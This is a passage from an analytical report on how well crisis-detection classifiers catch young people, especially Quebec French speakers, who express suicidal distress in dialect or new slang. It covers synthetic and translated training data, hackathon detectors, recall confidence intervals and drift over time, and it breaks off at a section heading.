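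Language models could also acquire a bias after their initial training. Developers often use a reward model, which scores possible answers, to teach a chatbot what people prefer. Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) found in *Rejected Dialects* that reward models matched people's preferences about 4% less accurately for texts in African American English than for mainstream ones. The reward models also tended to score the mainstream versions higher and to steer conversations towards mainstream English. The study did not test crisis messages, but it shows that adding dialect to the initial training text may not be enough to prevent this bias.

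### Why translated training data contains little dialect

When a language has few labelled crisis messages, developers can translate some from another language. In *The First Multilingual Model For The Detection of Suicide Texts*, Zevallos, Schoene and Ortega (2025) machine-translated 2,068 Spanish tweets, 498 of which expressed suicidal thoughts, into Catalan, English, German, Italian and Portuguese. They then fine-tuned three models on the results. The best model had F1 scores of 83–88%, depending on the language.

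French was not among the six languages. If a developer did the same for Quebec, the source tweets would already be short of unusual wording, because the earlier team found them by searching for known expressions of suicidal thoughts. Any regional idioms in them would come from Spanish-speaking places, and "chu à boutte" would appear in the translation only if the software introduced it.

Translation software would hardly ever produce Quebec expressions, because it usually picks the most probable wording. Suppose that, for a sentence about being exhausted, it gives standard French a probability of 90% and a Quebec expression 10%. Software that always picks the likelier wording would produce no Quebec expressions in 1,000 such sentences, whereas choosing in proportion to the probabilities would produce about 100. The translated data would therefore contain even less dialect than the text the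 software learned from.

Checks on the translations may not reveal that regional expressions are missing. Zevallos and colleagues used perplexity, which measures how predictable a text is to a language model, and treated low values as a sign of quality. But standard wording is usually more predictable than dialect, so a translation can score well because it has no regional expressions. They say people still need to check whether the translations keep the meaning. They also want to know how often a classifier gives early false negatives across dialects, which their scores by language don't measure.

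Translated data is still useful because it can teach a classifier the plain statements that people in Quebec and France share, such as "je veux mourir" ("I want to die"). But a test set made by translation would lack the same dialect expressions as the training data, so recall could look high while the classifier missed people who write in dialect. To find those misses, an operator needs messages that people in Quebec actually wrote, such as those sent to Kids Help Phone, a Canadian helpline for young people.

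Translating each new message before classifying it, as in the Lebanese study, avoids the need for labelled data in the dialect, but the translator must then handle the dialect correctly. If it turns "je file pas" into "I'm not leaving", the classifier gets no sign that the person was unwell, and changing its threshold can't recover that information.

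## Crisis detectors built for young people in Quebec

In March 2026, 80 teams spent a week building safeguards for a Kids Help Phone chatbot at a hackathon that Mila ran with the phone company Bell, the computing company Buzz HPC and the helpline itself. Mila's *Championing AI for good* asked for tools that worked in English and Canadian French, "with a nuanced understanding of regional idioms". Teams could use only synthetic data, meaning conversations that people or language models had made up.

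The rule protects privacy. In its launch announcement, Mila (2026) reports that 78% of young people who text the helpline say they have told it something they had never told anyone else. Badawi, Aitken and colleagues (2026) analysed 703,975 of the helpline's conversations from 2018 to 2023, with identifying details removed, in *Keyphrase Generative Representation of Youth Crisis Conversations Beyond Static Taxonomies*. They write that young people increasingly express distress through "evolving and context-specific language", which the hackathon teams had to imitate without seeing real examples.

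According to Mila's *Building Safer AI for Youth Mental Health*, 333 people took part, and the chatbot was still in development. Judges scored a written report and a live presentation as well as technical performance, so the teams were not ranked by recall. Mila's account gives no recall figures for the three winning teams.

Two detectors can be examined more closely. One is by Liminal, a team of four that did not place in the top three. The other is by Boammani Aser Lompo, who described it in a blog post three days after the event. Lompo doesn't name the hackathon, but the task matches Liminal's and the test set has the same number of conversations and crises, so the system almost certainly comes from the same event.

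### Liminal's simulated teenagers

In *Guardrail Design for the Kids Help Phone Virtual Assistant*, Lee, Chassé and colleagues describe how Liminal had a large language model, Mistral Large 3, play young people chatting with the helpline's chatbot. This produced 10,199 conversations, with a planned mix of 65% English, 20% Quebec French and 15% a blend of the two. For each conversation, software drew a topic, age, background, language and one of 11 storylines, such as distress that builds slowly or a false recovery. The instructions limited each message to 15 words and, for French and mixed conversations, specified contractions and words typical of Quebec.

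A language model then classified each conversation as high-risk or not. It ran up to five times per conversation, with a different amount of randomness each time, and the first answer to come up three times became the label. If each run had an independent 20% chance of being wrong, the majority would be wrong only about 6% of the time. But a model that can't interpret "je file pas" will probably misjudge it in all five runs, and then taking the majority doesn't help.

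About 40 search patterns in English and French, including "unalive" and "kms", could override the vote. Any conversation that matched one got a high-risk label, even if the "kms" was a joke about homework. Ali and colleagues found that most such language in private messages was exaggeration or humour, so the rule probably taught the classifier to raise false alarms on slang. Lee and colleagues criticise the chatbot for failing to tell coded language from dark humour, but the rule has the same limitation.

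The team used these conversations to train mmBERT, a small multilingual encoder. Five copies of the model, each trained on a different part of the data, score each conversation, and the system flags it if their weighted average reaches 0.38. If the average is within 0.18 of that threshold, the system scores three views of the conversation (its beginning and end, its end alone, and the user's messages alone) and uses the highest score. This is sensible because averaging can dilute an alarming passage, as it may have done in the SafeUT study.

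The simulated conversations also exposed at least 1,128 faulty replies by the chatbot. Nearly two-thirds of these were English answers to messages in French or a mix of French and English. In one test, the chatbot answered "je veux mourir" with general sympathy and didn't ask whether the person was safe. That sentence contains no dialect or slang, so some of the chatbot's problems with French were more basic than misunderstanding idioms.

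### Lompo's nine signals

Lompo (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter language model, to give a separate probability for each of nine signals. The signals are suicidal thoughts, self-harm, eating disorders, substance use, abuse, neglect, bullying, worry about someone else, and "testing", where a user who is not in distress probes how the assistant would react.

The system still needs a single decision. It could flag a conversation whenever the highest of the nine probabilities reached a threshold, but then a user who was clearly just testing the assistant would count the same as one who was clearly suicidal. Lompo instead put the nine probabilities into a logistic formula like the one used earlier for words:

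score = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w₁p₁ + … + w₉p₉ + b)))

Each p is the probability of one signal, each w is a weight learned from examples, and b is the bias. Lompo's post doesn't list the weights. With invented ones (4 for suicidal thoughts, 2 for self-harm, 1.5 for substance use, 0.5 for testing and a bias of −2), the two methods give quite different results:

| Signals detected | Highest probability | Final score |
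|---|---|---|
| Suicidal thoughts 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.83 |
| Testing 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.18 |
| Self-harm 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.35 |
| Self-harm 0.7 and substance use 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.61 |

In the last row, two moderate signals together push the score over 0.5, although neither would do so alone. The formula only adds signals up, so it can't learn that a particular pair indicates more danger than the two signals added together. Lompo suggests trying a small neural network to capture such combinations.

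Language models produced all the training conversations, either by writing new ones or by rewriting existing ones. For the new conversations, Lompo's prompts combined a persona, a source of stress and a writing style from prepared lists. The personas were aged 13 to 17 and spoke English or French as a first language, and the styles included abbreviations, switching between languages and phrasing from social media. Mistral's large model wrote the new French conversations, and both it and a Llama model wrote the English ones. The rewriting sometimes involved translation between English and French. The post refers to French only in general, with no mention of Quebec French.

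### Why generated conversations leave wording out

The slang and dialect in both datasets came from the developers' lists and instructions and from what the generating model had learned in training. Expressions that the developers didn't know and the model hadn't learned were therefore missing. Even those the model had learned may rarely appear, because generators, like translation software, tend to produce the most typical wording. Language models are also worse at Quebec expressions than at those from France, so this limit probably affects the French conversations more than the English ones.

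The quality checks can narrow the vocabulary further. In one of Lompo's methods, a language model acts as a jury, scoring whether a generated conversation is realistic and subtle and whether it contains the intended signal. The method sends low-scoring conversations back for rewriting. This should weed out stilted dialogue and conversations that state their subject too plainly. But if the generator uses a regional phrase for despair that the jury doesn't recognize, the jury may mark the signal as missing and reject a good example. Liminal's voting would keep the conversation but might label it safe, which is worse.

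Suppose, using invented numbers, that young people in Quebec have 100 expressions for feeling desperate. The generator uses 70 of them, and the model that checks the results interprets 60 of those correctly, so the classifier gets good examples of 60. If the developers take their test conversations from the same source, the test also covers only those 60 properly, and it can't show whether the classifier misses the 30 that the generator never used. Translated test sets have the same problem.

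Generated data is still useful because it can supply rare situations in large numbers, and the Liminal team had a good reason to want more data. *Liminal* (2026), a team member's short account of the project, reports that the team's first classifier got perfect recall and precision on the organisers' sample, the same data it was trained on. The team took this as a sign of overfitting, meaning it had memorised its examples instead of learning a pattern that works on new ones. In the team's results table, a classifier trained on the sample flagged nothing at a threshold of 0.50 and everything at 0.35. All of its scores must have fallen between those two values, so it had learned almost nothing that separated crises from other conversations.

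Young people from Quebec could supply some of the missing expressions by adding to the lists and correcting the generated messages. Lompo proposes further training on real conversations, anonymised and used with consent.

### Liminal's several results

Lee and colleagues give more than one headline figure for their system. The published rates are enough to work out the numbers of conversations behind them:

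| System | Recall | Precision | Crises caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example classifier given to teams | 0.095 | 0.286 | 4 of 42 | 10 |
| Liminal, summary page | 0.892 | 0.879 | 58 of 65 | 8 |
| Liminal, submitted model | 0.969 | 0.851 | 63 of 65 | 11 |
| Liminal, with a language model as judge | 0.857 | 0.621 | 36 of 42 | 22 |
| Lompo | 0.881 | 0.822 | 37 of 42 | 8 |

Liminal reports a best F1 score of 0.9065, achieved by the submitted model. Lee and colleagues don't name the test set, but it probably consisted of the team's own generated conversations, because they contrast it with the organisers' set, which they call "out-of-distribution". On the organisers' 94 conversations, 42 of which were crises, the best F1 was 0.720.

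Most of that drop came from false alarms. Recall fell from 0.969 to 0.857, while precision fell from 0.851 to 0.621. The two results aren't directly comparable, because both the test and the system changed. For the lower result, Liminal had added a second language model, Command A, to review conversations that scored close to the threshold. An encoder alone might have done worse. One of the team's earlier classifiers caught 37 of the 42 crises, as many as Lompo's system did, but only by also flagging 47 of the 52 harmless conversations.

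According to the summary page, Liminal's system catches 9.4 times as many crises as the baseline, but this compares the system's recall of 0.892 on one test set with the baseline's 0.095 on another. The baseline is the example classifier that the organisers supplied as a starting point, so its low recall doesn't mean that Kids Help Phone's own services miss nine crises in ten. The summary page also reports that the system caught all 42 high-risk cases in the organisers' set, but the only run in the results table with perfect recall flagged every conversation.

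Even the organisers' set may have been a slightly easy test for Liminal. The team had Gemini 2.0 Flash write extra training conversations modelled on crises that the classifier had missed "during validation". If those crises came from the organisers' set, the final system was trained on conversations resembling some of those it was tested on.

### How much 42 crises can show

Lompo's system caught 37 of 42 crises, a recall of 0.881. With so few cases, its recall on a larger set of similar conversations could be quite different. The Wilson interval, a standard method for small samples, gives the range of true recalls that fit the result reasonably well:

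(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the measured recall, n is the number of crises and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For 37 crises detected out of 42, the interval is centred on 0.849 with a margin of 0.099, so it runs from about 0.75 to 0.95. A system with recall in that range would miss between one crisis in twenty and one in four.

The interval for Liminal's 36 of 42 is 0.72 to 0.93. The two ranges overlap almost entirely and the systems differ by a single conversation, so recall is not a reason to prefer one over the other.

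The two systems do differ in their false alarms. If both were tested on the same 52 harmless conversations, Lompo's system wrongly flagged 8 (15%, 95% interval 8–28%) and Liminal's flagged 22 (42%, 30–56%), and the intervals don't overlap. If 100 of every 1,000 conversations were crises, Lompo's system would flag about 88 crises and 138 harmless conversations, while Liminal's would flag about 86 crises and 381 harmless ones.

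Neither Lompo nor Lee and colleagues report recall by language. If French made up 20% of the organisers' set, the share Liminal chose for its own data, about eight of the 42 crises would be in French. Lompo's overall recall of 0.881 would then be consistent with French recall anywhere from 3 out of 8, if all five misses were in French, to 8 out of 8, if all five were in English. Even if the French count were known to be 7 out of 8, its confidence interval would run from 0.53 to 0.98. The organisers would need roughly 160 crises in Quebec French to measure a recall of about 0.88 to within five points, and more to measure recall separately for messages that depend on an idiom.

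These intervals account for sampling error alone, and they apply to a real service only if the conversations it receives resemble the test conversations. Lompo calls the 94 conversations "real-world", but if they are the organisers' set, the hackathon's rule on synthetic data makes that description doubtful. Lompo also defines high risk as needing urgent support, so the label covers more than suicide and self-harm.

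Lompo reread the five missed conversations and judged all of them borderline. Lompo quotes two, one of them from someone stressed about starting at a new school, which hardly looks like a crisis. But removing the five would raise recall to 37 out of 37, which wouldn't be credible. Lompo doesn't report rereading the 37 conversations that were correctly detected, and some of those may be borderline too.

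### Mila's filter for chatbot replies

Mila (2025) launched its AI Safety Studio with the goal of producing safety filters within a year. In July 2026, it published a test version of the first, Mila's Suicide Prevention Guardrail, with the nonprofit ROOST. The guardrail is a small BERT classifier that developers can download for free and run on an ordinary computer.

ROOST's *Mila's Suicide Prevention Guardrail* reports an F1 score of 0.99 on 1,200 generated examples held out of training. On a smaller, handwritten set of indirect and coded cases, recall was around 0.89, so the classifier missed about one harmful example in nine, compared with something like one in 100 on the generated set. Some of that gap is expected because the handwritten set was deliberately hard. ROOST doesn't say how many cases the set contained, so the uncertainty could be as large as in the hackathon results, or larger.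 Its writers could also include only codes they knew.

The guardrail checks the chatbot's replies before they are sent and flags those that encourage suicide or give instructions for it. It doesn't detect people at risk. Mila (2026) says in the July announcement that this version checks replies one at a time and that checking users' messages is left to future work. The guardrail's recall of 0.89 is the share of harmful replies it flags, so it can't be compared with Lompo's 0.881, which is a share of people in crisis.

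Checking the chatbot's replies avoids part of the dialect problem, because a chatbot will usually answer in fairly standard language even if the user writes "chu à boutte". But suppose a teenager writes "je file pas" ("I'm not feeling well") and the chatbot misinterprets it as "I'm not leaving" and offers to keep chatting. The guardrail would be unlikely to flag that reply, because nothing in it encourages suicide, and nobody would learn that the teenager was unwell. Detecting this would require a separate classifier that reads the teenager's own message.

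ROOST plans filters that do this, along with multilingual versions and ones that analyze several messages together. Neither announcement gives results for French. Ponak's *Welcoming Mistral's Shieldstral to the ROOST Model Community* still listed the guardrail among ROOST's models in August 2026 and mentioned no newer version.

University Affairs reported that after a year Mila would review how many cases of distress the studio's filters correctly detect and their rate of false positives. Neither measure is recall, the share of all cases that a filter detects, so a filter could do well on both and still miss most people in distress who write in Quebec French.

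## Measuring what is missed and how it grows with time

To calculate recall, an operator has to find the crises that the classifier missed. Most test sets contain few of these because of how developers collect the messages.

### Why ordinary test scores are too high

Crises are rare, so developers who label messages at random find few of them. Searching for likely phrases takes much less work. Swaminathan and colleagues started with 54,263 patient messages and discarded the 50,213 that contained none of the phrases on their list. They drew both their training messages and their first test set from what remained. The recall of 0.99 on that test set therefore applies only to people who used a listed phrase.

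Their later test on live messages included messages without a listed phrase, but nobody checked a random sample of them. The team assumed that an unflagged message was harmless unless a staff member had passed it to the crisis specialists, so when the classifier and the staff both missed a crisis, the team counted the classifier's decision as correct.

Data collected from forums has a similar gap. For part of *Text Psychometrics*, Low, Mair and colleagues (2026) collected posts from 11 Reddit forums, including ones named for suicide and self-harm, and had models predict which forum each post came from. This is a reasonable way to get thousands of labelled posts, but people who post in a forum about suicide have already chosen to name the subject, so the data leaves out those who hint at it in a gaming chat.

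The same paper shows that a model can score well and still miss obvious phrases. Low and colleagues tested models on conversations from Crisis Text Line, covering 13 issues from suicide to bullying. They then tested the models on short phrases that clinicians had judged to be obvious expressions of each issue, such as "I'm a burden" for feeling like a burden. Two versions of one method had the same average AUC of 0.82 on the conversations. The version that compared texts with a single typical phrase recognised only 51% of the obvious phrases, while the version that used the whole list recognised all of them.

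The perfect result was expected, since that version was built from the phrases in the test. The 51% is more useful because the AUC didn't reveal it. An operator could run the same check with phrases supplied by teenagers or Quebec French speakers, though it would cover only expressions that someone thought to list. Low and colleagues left out conversations from 2020 and 2021 to avoid concerns specific to the pandemic, so their scores don't cover a period when people's subjects and vocabulary changed quickly.

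Developers usually split their data at random. If a new word appears in March, some of the messages containing it go into the training set and others into the test set. The classifier is then tested on a word it was trained on, an advantage it won't have with next year's new words.

### Reading messages that the classifier did not flag

The most direct way to measure missed crises is to read a random sample of unflagged conversations. Suppose a helpline has 10,000 conversations, and its classifier flags 2,500, of which 1,500 are real crises. Reviewers read 500 of the 7,500 unflagged conversations and find 15 crises, or 3%. That implies about 225 missed crises and a recall of 1,500 / 1,725 = 0.87. Allowing for sampling error, the true recall is probably between 0.80 and 0.92.

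This works because crises are fairly common at a helpline. They were much rarer among the 92,676 telehealth messages without a listed phrase, where staff found 28, about one in 3,300. Reviewers who read a random sample of 500 of those messages would most likely find none, but the true rate could still be as high as about 0.6% (3/n for a sample of n messages with no crises). In 92,676 messages that would be 556 missed crises, more than the 529 that the phrase list let through.

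Operators can search for missed messages more efficiently by reading a larger share of those that scored just below the threshold, then weighting the results to correct for the oversampling. They would still need to sample the lowest-scoring messages, since a message in unfamiliar slang may be among them.

Another way to measure missed messages is to start from people instead of wording. Swaminathan and colleagues used a record of patients who had told staff about a crisis, and examined messages those patients had written in the previous seven days. Of these 606 messages, 60% were crises, compared with 2.8% of 596 chosen at random. Both groups had already been filtered with the phrase list. Without that filter, the same record could help find crisis messages that use unlisted words, though only from patients whose crisis later became known.

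Reviewers can overlook crises too, especially in a dialect they don't speak, so their labels need checking. At Sahar, the Israeli helpline, volunteers label each chat as it happens. For *Predicting imminent suicide risk in a crisis hotline chat using machine learning*, three clinical psychologists reviewed 600 randomly chosen chats, 200 each from those the volunteers had labelled as not suicidal, general suicide risk and imminent suicide risk. The "not suicidal" chats matter most here, because any crises the volunteers overlooked would be among them.

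### The same message in two kinds of language

If a classifier has lower recall for people in Quebec than for people in France, the cause may be dialect, or the two groups may write about different problems or be in different degrees of danger. The paired test suggested earlier for slang can separate these explanations if fluent speakers rewrite each message in the other dialect without changing its meaning.

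Pairing also makes a small test more informative. Suppose a classifier flags 90 of 100 crisis messages in standard French and 80 of the same 100 rewritten in Quebec French. If 12 messages lost their flag in the rewriting and 2 gained one, the other 86 got the same result in both versions, so the test leaves them out. If the rewriting made no difference, a split as uneven as 12 to 2 would arise by chance only about 1% of the time. With 100 unrelated messages in each group, a gap as large as the one between recalls of 0.90 and 0.80 would arise by chance about 5% of the time, which is borderline.

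The weak point of this comparison is that the two versions may not mean the same thing. A speaker might reword "I can't go on" as an expression closer to "I've had enough of this week", which the classifier would be right to score lower. Other speakers should rate the danger in each version without seeing the other, and researchers should drop pairs whose ratings differ.

People asked to write in dialect may also overdo it, or use expressions they would never use when upset. So the test can show that certain wording lowers scores, but not how often people in crisis use that wording. No one seems to have published such a test for crisis messages. The nearest examples are Wegmann and colleagues' software rewriting and the general-knowledge questions that people translated into Arabic dialects.

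### How many crises each group needs

For a rough estimate of recall R to within a margin m, the number of real crises needed is:

n = 3.84 × R(1 − R) / m²

The 3.84 is 1.96 squared, for a 95% interval.

| True recall | Crises needed for ±10 points | Crises needed for ±5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 96 | 384 |
| 0.8 | 61 | 246 |
| 0.9 | 35 | 138 |

The formula is too optimistic for small samples with high recall, and nobody knows the recall in advance. About 100 crises per group is a sensible minimum. If the classifier catches 85 of them, the interval runs from about 0.77 to 0.91, which is enough to rule out very low recall but not to confirm that the classifier works as well for that group as for others. Researchers need about 200 crises in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between recalls of 0.90 and 0.80, and nearly 700 for a difference between 0.90 and 0.85.

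The telehealth results show the effect of sample size on real data. With 557 crises, the interval for recall was 0.96 to 0.99, but for patients aged 18 to 21, with about 40 crises, it was 0.87 to 1.00. Daily recall ranged from 0.89 to 1.00 over the month. With about 18 crises a day, two misses are enough to lower recall to 0.89, so an operator watching daily recall could easily mistake chance variation for language drift.

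These are counts of crises, and the number of messages to read can be far larger. If a dialect accounts for a tenth of all crises, finding 100 in that dialect means finding about 1,000 overall. At the telehealth company's rate of 0.55%, reviewers reading every message would need to read about 180,000. At a helpline where one conversation in six is a crisis, they would need to read about 6,000 conversations.

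### Training on the past and testing on the future

A test of language drift has to train on older messages and test on newer ones. In *No Time Like the Present*, Justen, Müller and Niemann (2022) compared this chronological split with the usual random one, using 256,173 comments submitted to a German newspaper between November 2018 and June 2020. Professional moderators had judged every comment before publication and rejected about 6.6%, so the data contained no unreviewed comments that might have been abusive.

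The researchers trained one classifier on comments from the first year and another on the same number of comments from the whole period. They tested both on the same comments from the last eight months, none of which were in either training set. The classifier trained on the whole period had an F1 score of 0.632, and the one trained only on older comments had 0.590. The average conceals a sudden change:

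| Month of test comments | F1, trained on older comments | F1, trained on the whole period |
|---|---|---|
| November 2019 | 0.655 | 0.693 |
| February 2020 | 0.593 | 0.636 |
| March 2020 | 0.525 | 0.642 |
| June 2020 | 0.473 | 0.572 |

Between February and March 2020, the older classifier lost seven points while the newer one gained slightly. The drop was probably caused by COVID-19. "Corona" appeared 123 times in the January and February comments and 3,019 times in the March and April ones. Both classifiers were tested on the same comments, so harder comments in March can't alone explain the drop.

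Justen and colleagues then divided the data into five periods of four months, trained a classifier on each and tested it on all the others. Scores generally fell as the periods got further apart, by up to 0.31 when a classifier was tested on later comments, but there was little or no loss on earlier ones. The researchers suggest that this is because old words stay in the news as new ones arrive, so a classifier trained on comments from 2020 has seen most of the vocabulary of 2019, while one trained on comments from 2019 hasn't seen the newer words.

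The size of these losses wouldn't carry over directly to a crisis service. The classifiers used only the 3,000 most frequent words and word pairs, so they could not use new words at all. Encoders can use a new word's fragments and context, but this may not help very much. Justen and colleagues cite an Italian study of hate speech in which a BERT model's F1 fell by 0.227 over six months, compared with 0.284 for an older design.

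It is also unclear how many more abusive comments the German classifiers missed. In June 2020, the older classifier's F1 score of 0.473 was lower than both its precision (0.604) and its recall (0.605), which is impossible for a single category. The published figures must be averages over abusive and acceptable comments, so 0.605 is not the share of abusive comments it caught.

### When language changes slowly

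Some kinds of writing hardly change over time. In *Building for Tomorrow*, Alkhalifa, Kochkina and Zubiaga (2022) trained classifiers on each year of three collections and tested them on all the other years. The collections were tweets about gender equality from 2014 to 2019, general tweets from 2013 to 2020, and Amazon book reviews from 2000 to 2018.

Scores on both sets of tweets fell as the gap between training and test years grew. On the book reviews, classifiers did as well on future years as on the years they were trained on, and sometimes slightly better, even with gaps of more than a decade. People apparently still praise and condemn books in much the same words. In the tweets, around 60% of the distinct words in any year appeared in no other year.

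Whether performance fell more on older or newer text also varied. On the gender-equality tweets, BERT lost more than 10% on tweets from five years later and more than 15% on tweets from five years earlier. Justen and colleagues found the opposite, so a model trained on newer data may not work well on older text.

The choice of algorithm made little difference to how quickly scores fell. Vocabulary was a better guide, and Alkhalifa and colleagues propose a "familiarity score" that an operator can calculate without labelling anything:

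familiarity = words shared by old and new messages / words found only in the new messages

If new messages contain 10,000 different words and 9,000 of them also occur in the training data, familiarity is 9,000 / 1,000 = 9. If only 8,000 do, it drops to 4. Across the three collections, the correlation between familiarity and classifier performance was between 0.49 and 0.58, which makes familiarity useful as a warning. But it cannot detect an old word with a new meaning, and a code word used by a few people at risk would barely change it.

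Crisis messages probably fall somewhere between tweets and book reviews in how quickly a classifier's recall declines. "I want to die" has meant the same thing for centuries, so recall for plain statements should decline little. Most of the additional people missed over time would be those who use newer words.

### What newer studies add

Later research mostly confirms that it matters whether a model's training data is older or newer than the text it is applied to. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) reports that language models predict text less well the further its year is from that of their training data, and that the decline is greater when the training data is older. *Tokenizer Fertility and Zero-Shot Performance of Foundation Models on Ukrainian Legal Text* (2026) found the same asymmetry in classifiers of court documents from before and during the war with Russia.

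The Ukrainian study also tested two large language models without giving them any labelled examples. Their accuracy was 25–29 points lower on documents from the full-scale war than on pre-war ones. This is a reason not to assume that large models are immune to drift, but drift may not explain the whole drop. Wartime cases may be harder to classify, and the study, unlike the German one, had no model trained on recent documents for comparison.

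Sudden events still cause the largest reported losses. *Zero-Training Temporal Drift Detection for Transformer Sentiment Models* (2025) found accuracy drops of up to 23.4% on posts about COVID-19 and 15.6% on posts about an election. By contrast, *Narratives to Numbers* (2025) found no decay in classifiers of newspaper articles about economic policy. One encoder, Longformer, had an F1 score of 77.07 when tested on articles from after its training period and 76.65 with a random split. The two test sets contained different articles, so a small loss could have gone unnoticed, but one would expect the language of edited newspaper articles to be stable.

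Mental health studies have mostly not measured how many more people a model misses as language changes. *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer* (2026) deals with suicide-risk models that become outdated, but those models use coded health records, where changes come from sources such as new diagnosis codes. *Depression Risk Assessment in Social Media via Large Language Models* (2026) tracked average risk scores in several Reddit communities from January 2024 to July 2025. The scores stayed fairly steady, with a moderate rise in 2025, and the paper describes this as a good sign for a monitoring system. But recall could have fallen without changing the average score much, if more people were in distress and the model missed more of them because of new wording.

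### FAIIR, the strongest evidence of stability

The best evidence that recall need not fall over time comes from Kids Help Phone. Obadinma, Lachana and colleagues (2024) describe *FAIIR*, a tool that suggests which of 19 issues, such as suicide, grief or bullying, a finished text conversation involved. Normally the crisis responder (a volunteer or professional) adds these tags after the conversation. FAIIR combines three Longformer models that the team further pretrained on the helpline's conversations.

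The team had 703,975 conversations from January 2018 to February 2023 and randomly set aside 140,795 of them for testing. They then ran a silent test on 84,832 conversations from February to September 2023. Averaged over conversations, recall fell from 0.81 on the random test set to 0.79 on the later conversations, precision from 0.58 to 0.57, and F1 from 0.64 to 0.62. Vector Institute's *Transforming Youth Mental Health Support* (2025), an account of the version published in *npj Digital Medicine*, gives the drop as under 2%.

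The detailed table in the February 2025 preprint seems to show something much worse. At a threshold of 0.25, recall for suicide appears to fall from 0.87 to 0.74. But the same table gives a recall of 0.87 in the silent test at the higher threshold of 0.5. Raising a threshold can't increase recall, and the table has this impossible pattern for all 19 issues, so the labels on the two silent-test rows must have been swapped. With the labels corrected, the results at 0.25 are:

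| Issue | Recall, random split | Recall, silent test | Precision, random split | Precision, silent test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| Self-harm | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Depressed | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| Isolated | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| Prank | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.34 | 0.26 |

Recall for suicide and self-harm didn't change to two decimal places. The silent test included 14,797 suicide conversations, too many for this to be luck. The result is evidence against the view that every classifier decays quickly.

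Part of the explanation is that the test was short. The training data ran up to the month the test began, so no test conversation was more than about eight months newer than the data. Some people wrote to the helpline in both the training and test periods. FAIIR also learned from 422,385 labelled conversations, compared with 5,007 comments for each of the German classifiers in the four-month test.

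The larger reason is probably that FAIIR reads the whole conversation. Suppose a teenager opens with a phrase that the model has never seen. A responder who suspects danger will ask directly about suicide, and the teenager may then answer in plain words that the model can recognize. A classifier that sorts a queue has only the opening message. Low and colleagues found that their model got better at predicting which Crisis Text Line conversations would need emergency services as it read more messages, which supports this explanation.

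FAIIR also receives each conversation's priority from the helpline's existing triage system, in a sentence the team added at the start. The priority depends on the person's first words, and any of 56 English or 73 French words raises it automatically. In the random-split test, FAIIR's recall for suicide was 0.93 in high-priority conversations and 0.84 in medium-priority ones, so it missed more than twice the share of suicide cases in the medium-priority group. Some of that gap is expected, since people with a plan tend to talk about it more explicitly.

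All these figures, including recall, measure agreement with the responders' tags, which can be wrong and which nobody normally reviews. When other responders reread 40 conversations, the original tags included on average only 56% of the issues these reviewers identified, while FAIIR's suggestions included 82%. The tags are probably better overall, because those 40 conversations were chosen to be hard.

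Stable recall can also hide a decline in a small group. Recall can fall by almost one percentage point and still round to 0.87. If people using new slang made up 5% of the suicide conversations, their recall could have dropped by nearly 20 points without changing the rounded result. Despite its stable recall, FAIIR left the suicide tag off roughly 1,900 conversations that responders had given that tag.

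A fairer test of queue sorting would use opening messages in the order they arrive. *Assessing Suicide Risk in Arabic Crisis Helpline Calls* recommends testing on consecutive calls before any practical use, because a sample picked afterwards may leave out some calls, such as those that were too short. It also advises telling staff in advance how many extra reviews to expect each week.

### What the demographic scores can show

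Obadinma and colleagues compared FAIIR's performance across 27 groups defined by gender, sexual orientation, identity and ethnicity, and concluded that it was consistent. The evidence for this is good for the larger groups. Recall was 0.86 for both male and female users, and between 0.85 and 0.87 for heterosexual, gay or lesbian, and bisexual users.

The smaller groups had too few conversations to support the conclusion. The test included 74 conversations with Indigenous users and 10 with people who identified as First Nations, and the scores average over all 19 issues. If a sixth of the 74 conversations involved suicide, that would be about 12 crises, far below the minimum of 100. The team also reports a p-value below 0.001 as showing no significant difference, but a value that low normally indicates a significant difference.

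Everyone in these groups filled in an optional survey after the conversation, which only 17% of users did. Three-quarters of respondents were female, and over three-quarters had European ancestry. People who stopped replying or were too distressed to continue are unlikely to have answered questions about their background.

The survey respondents seem to have been unrepresentative of the test set. Recall was 0.85 or more for almost every large group of respondents, but 0.81 for the whole test set. If the team calculated both figures in the same way, FAIIR did worse for people who didn't answer the survey, and nobody knows which groups they belonged to.

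None of the 27 groups is defined by language or dialect. The French trigger words show that the helpline expects messages in French, but Obadinma and colleagues don't say how many conversations were in French or how well FAIIR did on them. Longformer's developers trained it on English, so FAIIR may not do well in French. The helpline could check this without a survey, because software can identify French from the text, at least in long conversations. If only 5% of the suicide conversations in the silent test were in French, that would still be about 740, enough to estimate recall to within about two and a half percentage points.

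## Keeping a classifier up to date

FAIIR kept its recall for suicide over about eight months without retraining, but it was trained on hundreds of thousands of labelled examples and classified finished conversations. A classifier given only short or opening messages will probably need updating sooner. To update one, staff first have to notice a new wording, learn what it means from the people who use it, and collect and label examples. The old version keeps missing people while developers extend a word list or retrain the model, reset the threshold, test the result on old and new messages, and release it.

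### What a twelve-week delay costs

Suppose a service gets 200 crisis messages a week and 5% of them, or 10, use a new wording. The classifier's recall on that wording is 0.5 now and would be 0.9 after an update, so each week it misses five people instead of one. If the update takes L weeks:

additional misses = 200 × 0.05 × (0.9 − 0.5) × L = 4L

A 12-week lag therefore costs 48 additional misses. The table divides the 12 weeks among the steps in an invented but plausible way.

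| Step | Weeks | Additional misses |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the wording | 3 | 12 |
| Learn what it means | 1 | 4 |
| Collect and label examples | 5 | 20 |
| Retrain and reset the threshold | 1 | 4 |
| Test and release | 2 | 8 |

Faster computers would hardly shorten the time it takes to update a classifier, because people's work takes up most of it. In *ContiGuard*, Kang, Miao and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to recognise toxic comments in one kind of disguised wording after another. Each round of training took about nine minutes with a fifth of their data.

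A delay also shortens the time in which the updated classifier can catch a word before people stop using it. If people drop the word after 20 weeks, the updated classifier can catch it for only eight weeks and prevents 32 misses. If they drop it within 12 weeks, the update comes too late to prevent any.

### Noticing new wording

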